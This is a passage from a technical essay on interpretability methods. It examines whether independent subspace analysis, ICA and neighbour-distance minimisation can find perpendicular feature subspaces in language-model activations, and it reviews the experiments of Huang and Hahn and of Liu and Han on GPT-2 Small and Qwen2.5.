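where the sum runs over the other groups. If (2s − 1)·μ is below 1, u₁ must be zero, so all the others are zero too and the two codes agree. Rearranging gives s < ½·(1 + 1/μ), the same condition that Dalili and Mahdavi cite in support of SASA's group selection.

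For the three rings, μ is 0.5 and the condition allows only one active ring at a time. Two active rings can't be identified uniquely, because any two of the planes span all four dimensions, so each of the three pairs could explain every activation. The condition also fails for SASA's much larger GPT-2 dictionary.

Much of the superposition may happen inside groups, so the groups themselves could still be perpendicular even when features far outnumber dimensions. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained a toy network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. In the trained network, features from the same group overlapped, but the two groups were perpendicular and took up about five dimensions each.

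In that experiment each group was active 75% of the time. When Huang and Hahn reduced this to 25%, the groups were no longer quite perpendicular. When they compressed four groups into ten dimensions, the two groups whose individual features were rarest overlapped. Perpendicular groups are therefore plausible for a few variables that have a value on nearly every token, such as the identity of the previous token, but much less plausible for thousands of features that each appear on a small share of the text.

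### Features that occur together

Independence between groups is also doubtful. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists dependence between features among the limits of classical ICA on activations, and such dependence is common in text. Huang and Hahn decided not to test their method on city attributes because many of them, such as country and continent, share a lot of information. They doubted that a model would naturally keep these attributes in separate subspaces, and thought their method might merge them even if it did.

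A city's country determines its continent, so if the model represented both, they would form a single irreducible component under Theis's definition. A researcher might reasonably want to separate them, but independence alone gives no basis for doing so.

Co-occurrence alone is a less serious problem. Suppose two rings lie in perpendicular planes and always appear together or not at all, but their positions are independent when both are present. The groups are dependent, since the presence of one guarantees the presence of the other. The correct planes still have lower total entropy than blends of the two, because each ring is a thin curve in its own plane, while in a blended plane the points spread over an area. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole activation, so the groups with the lowest total entropy also have the least mutual information between them. A method that measures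 mutual information directly would therefore still find the rings.

### Values that are neither centred nor round

The image experiments assumed a probability density instead of measuring entropy, which causes problems that assuming independence alone would not. The density makes small norms the most likely and all directions equally likely, but weekday activations cluster at seven angles. Their distance from the centre varies with intensity.

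The bunching mostly does no harm, because seven points on a circle have the same norm as points spread evenly around it, so the density gives the correct plane the same score either way. The distribution of norms matters more. Take again two rings of radius 1 in perpendicular planes, equally common and with unrelated positions, and call the points on them u₁ and u₂. With the exponential density, fitting the model minimises the average sum of group norms. The alternative grouping in the table replaces u₁ and u₂ with (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2.

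| Rings present | Sum of norms, correct planes | Average sum, blended planes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both | 2 | 1.80 |

The correct planes have the lower average if the rings usually appear apart. If more than about 81% of the inputs with one ring also contain the other, the blended planes have the lower average. Two variables that are present on every token could therefore be mixed together even if they are independent. The density suits rare features, but those are the ones that don't fit into perpendicular groups.

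Features may not be centred on zero either. Bhalla and colleagues allow each manifold a fixed offset, and the cone-shaped weekday clusters in GPT-2 have such an offset. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) found that ICA components of word embeddings tend to be binary and to point in only one direction from zero.

Both ICA and independent subspace analysis subtract the mean before fitting, after which the group norm may no longer show whether a feature is present. If a feature is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, centring changes these values to ½ and −½, which have the same norm. If the feature is 1 on only 1% of inputs, the norm is 0.99 when it is present and 0.01 when it is absent, so centring does no real harm.

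In an extreme case, Huang and Hahn found a 32-dimensional subspace of GPT-2 Small where almost all activations pointed in a similar direction. Their lengths in the examples ranged from about 10 to 50, but the activation for the end-of-text token had a length of about 2,000. A round density centred on zero would describe these activations very badly.

### Strength or position?

Models of complex cells keep the norm and ignore the phase, whereas for weekdays the angle matters more. Independent subspace analysis itself retains both.

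Huang and Hahn interpret a subspace using the direction of activations within it and ignore the norm, whereas the vision researchers relied on the norm. They project an activation onto the subspace and collect other inputs whose projections point in almost the same direction, usually with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. In one subspace of GPT-2 Small, activations from around positions 118, 384 and 565 in their texts each retrieved tokens near the same position. From the norm, one could learn at most that a token has a position, which is true of every token.

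Ignoring the norm doesn't always work. In the subspace where nearly all activations point the same way, they differ mainly in norm, and Huang and Hahn could not say with confidence what the norm means.

### Shifts in images, alternatives in text

Two filters of different phase belong together because when an edge pattern moves slightly, its two coordinates rotate within their plane. Karkada and colleagues showed that the months have a similar symmetry in text statistics. Moving every month forward by one leaves the table of associations nearly unchanged and rotates the ring of months by 30 degrees. In both cases, the symmetry pairs a cosine with a sine.

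The symmetry is weaker in text than in photographs. Similar edges occur at every position in photographs, and a shift affects all the filters at once. Moving every month forward in a document about Christmas would make the document false. The symmetry of the months holds only approximately, in how twelve words are used, and it does not apply to colours or temperatures.

Many groups of values have no natural order, so smooth shifting can't explain them. Huang and Hahn suggest mutual exclusion instead. If the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token, so a network can store the possible tokens in overlapping directions without confusing them. Their toy features had no order within a group, yet each group got its own subspace. The phases of an edge also exclude one another, because an edge at one place has only one phase. Mutual exclusion may therefore describe what image groups and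 activation groups have in common better than smooth shifting does.

Mutually exclusive features don't necessarily form an irreducible feature. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, they are a mixture if they are stored in perpendicular directions. Huang and Hahn's comparison of their groups to these irreducible features works better when the mutually exclusive features have to share dimensions, as the 20 features in five dimensions did.

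### Curves that spread over many dimensions

Every method that looks for subspaces treats a feature as a flat subspace, but the feature's values may lie on a curve that spans far more dimensions than it has degrees of freedom. Dalili and Mahdavi define a feature's dimension as the dimension of its subspace and acknowledge that its manifold may have fewer dimensions.

The two numbers can be far apart for a ring built from several waves. Suppose the variance of the wave with n cycles falls as 1/n², roughly as the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts when associations between words decay exponentially at a slow rate.

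| Waves kept | Dimensions | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 6 | 83% |
| 6 | 12 | 91% |
| 12 | 24 | 95% |

There is no obvious number of waves at which to stop. Real curves can be more compact, and six dimensions were enough to capture 95% of the variance in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts. But a method with a fixed group size still has to split any curve that needs more dimensions than one group has. With groups of two, the first wave goes into one group and the second into another. Doubling the angle in the first group gives the position in the second, so the two groups are strongly dependent.

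Larger groups avoid splitting a feature, but fewer of them fit. A 768-dimensional activation space can hold 384 perpendicular planes, but only 32 perpendicular subspaces of 24 dimensions. Large groups may still be acceptable for interventions, since swapping the contents of a subspace moves the whole feature even if the shape of its curve is unknown.

### What happened when researchers tried ICA?

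ICA did poorly against sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M in 2023, but that result is now mostly of historical interest, because Liu and Han traced part of the weakness to the software, which often failed to converge. On a million unprocessed activations per layer, standard ICA converged in only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Scaling each activation to length one raised this to 8, and accepting a fit once 95% of its components had stabilised raised it to 10. For the remaining layers, they halved the number of components until the fit succeeded. Scaling activations to length one resembles dividing image patches by their contrast, since both remove a strength that all the components share.

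Liu and Han then drew 150 components at random from three models, and annotators gave 127 of them high-confidence labels. A second expert tested these labels with new prompts, fully supporting 121, partly supporting 6 and rejecting none. A simple classifier also recognised topics from a few ICA components nearly as well as from a few components of public sparse autoencoders. ICA did better when the researchers removed a few components to disrupt one topic and leave others alone, though the gap closed as they removed more.

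So a method that allows no more components than dimensions can still find much of what is in an activation, even if the network has many more features than dimensions. These tests don't show that ICA found all the features or that its components were independent.

They also don't address groups. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) applies ICA to neurons' signals to find functional networks, as neuroscientists do with brain scans, but each network is again a single component. The improvements to ICA that Liu and Han propose for future work don't include a subspace version. As of October 2026, no prominent published work appears to have run independent subspace analysis itself on a language model's activations, although another paper could easily have included it as a baseline.

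Scale may be one reason. Szabó and Lőrincz described examples with a few hundred dimensions as a possible first step towards large problems in *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*. Even the residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions.

### Partitioning a layer by neighbour distance

The closest thing to a direct test is Huang and Hahn's own method, neighbour-distance minimisation. It divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces, without labels, in five steps:

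1. Rotate the activations and cut their coordinates into equal groups, 32 at a time for GPT-2 Small.
2. In each group, find every activation's nearest neighbour among up to about 410,000 others.
3. Adjust the rotation to reduce the distances to these neighbours.
4. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between groups and merge pairs that share too much for their size.
5. Continue until no pair exceeds the threshold.

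If R_g is the part of the rotation that belongs to group g, the rotation minimises the average over activations x of

Σ ‖R_g·x − R_g·x′‖

where the sum runs over groups and x′ is the activation whose projection onto group g is nearest to that of x. In a group that contains one variable, the projections concentrate around a limited set of values, so near neighbours are easy to find. In a group that mixes parts of two variables, they spread over all the combinations.

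Nearest-neighbour distances are also a standard way to estimate entropy. As with the two rings, lowering the total entropy of the groups lowers the dependence between them, so Huang and Hahn have almost the same goal as Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz's formulation of independent subspace analysis, though they don't cite that literature. Their version skips whitening, assumes no particular density, and lets groups grow during training. The link to entropy is only approximate, because they sum the distances, while the usual estimate sums the logarithms of the distances.

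They tested the subspaces in GPT-2 Small on two tasks whose mechanisms other researchers had already worked out. One is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other is to predict a later year after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". For each of five pieces of information, such as the previous token or the starting year, they copied one subspace at a time from a prompt where that information differed and measured how much the output changed. If one subspace holds the information, nearly all of the change should come from copying that one.

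They summarised this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every subspace has the same effect and approaches 1 when one subspace has the entire effect. The scores below are averages over the five tests, each scored three times: on the raw effects, on the effects divided by each subspace's dimension, and on the effects divided by its variance.

| Source of the subspaces | Average Gini coefficient |
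|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Principal components | 0.38 |
| Clustered autoencoder latents | 0.56 |
| Neighbour-distance minimisation | 0.71 |

The clearest result was for the previous token at layer 4. Copying one 64-dimensional subspace changed the output score by 3.60, while copying the next most important subspace changed it by 0.03.

The comparison with clustered latents is harder to interpret. To obtain perpendicular subspaces, Huang and Hahn processed the clusters in sequence and removed from each one the directions already assigned to earlier clusters. If the autoencoder's features overlap, this damages the later clusters. On the raw effects, the clustered latents also concentrated the information better on two of the five tests. Both methods' scores come from the settings that did best on these same tests. That alone doesn't explain the gap,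 since 22 of the 24 settings for neighbour-distance minimisation scored above 0.56. The choice of text made a larger difference. On a dataset similar to GPT-2's training data, the best score was only 0.61.

The method also gave useful results in larger models. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, texts claiming that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked for the field of his prize. The model repeated the claim about 60% of the time and otherwise relied on what it had learned in training. Huang and Hahn found one subspace that mattered only for the learned answer and another that was crucial for the answer in the text. They caution that these subspaces may carry supporting information, such as the person's name, instead of the answers.

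The method can only return perpendicular subspaces, so these results don't show that a network's features are perpendicular. At layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, it produced 11 subspaces. Five tracked the last few tokens, one each tracked repetition, the previous token, position and topic, and two had no clear meaning. Nearly all of these subspaces represent broad variables that have a value on every token, and perpendicular subspaces are most plausible for variables of this kind.

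The method couldn't isolate a plane for the weekday, since no group has fewer than 32 dimensions. Huang and Hahn expect variables with only a few values, such as sentiment, to occupy much smaller subspaces, but they haven't looked for them. In their toy models, they started from groups of two dimensions and exactly recovered the right subspaces when there were 12 dimensions in total. With 64 dimensions and four true groups, the search got stuck and returned five groups.
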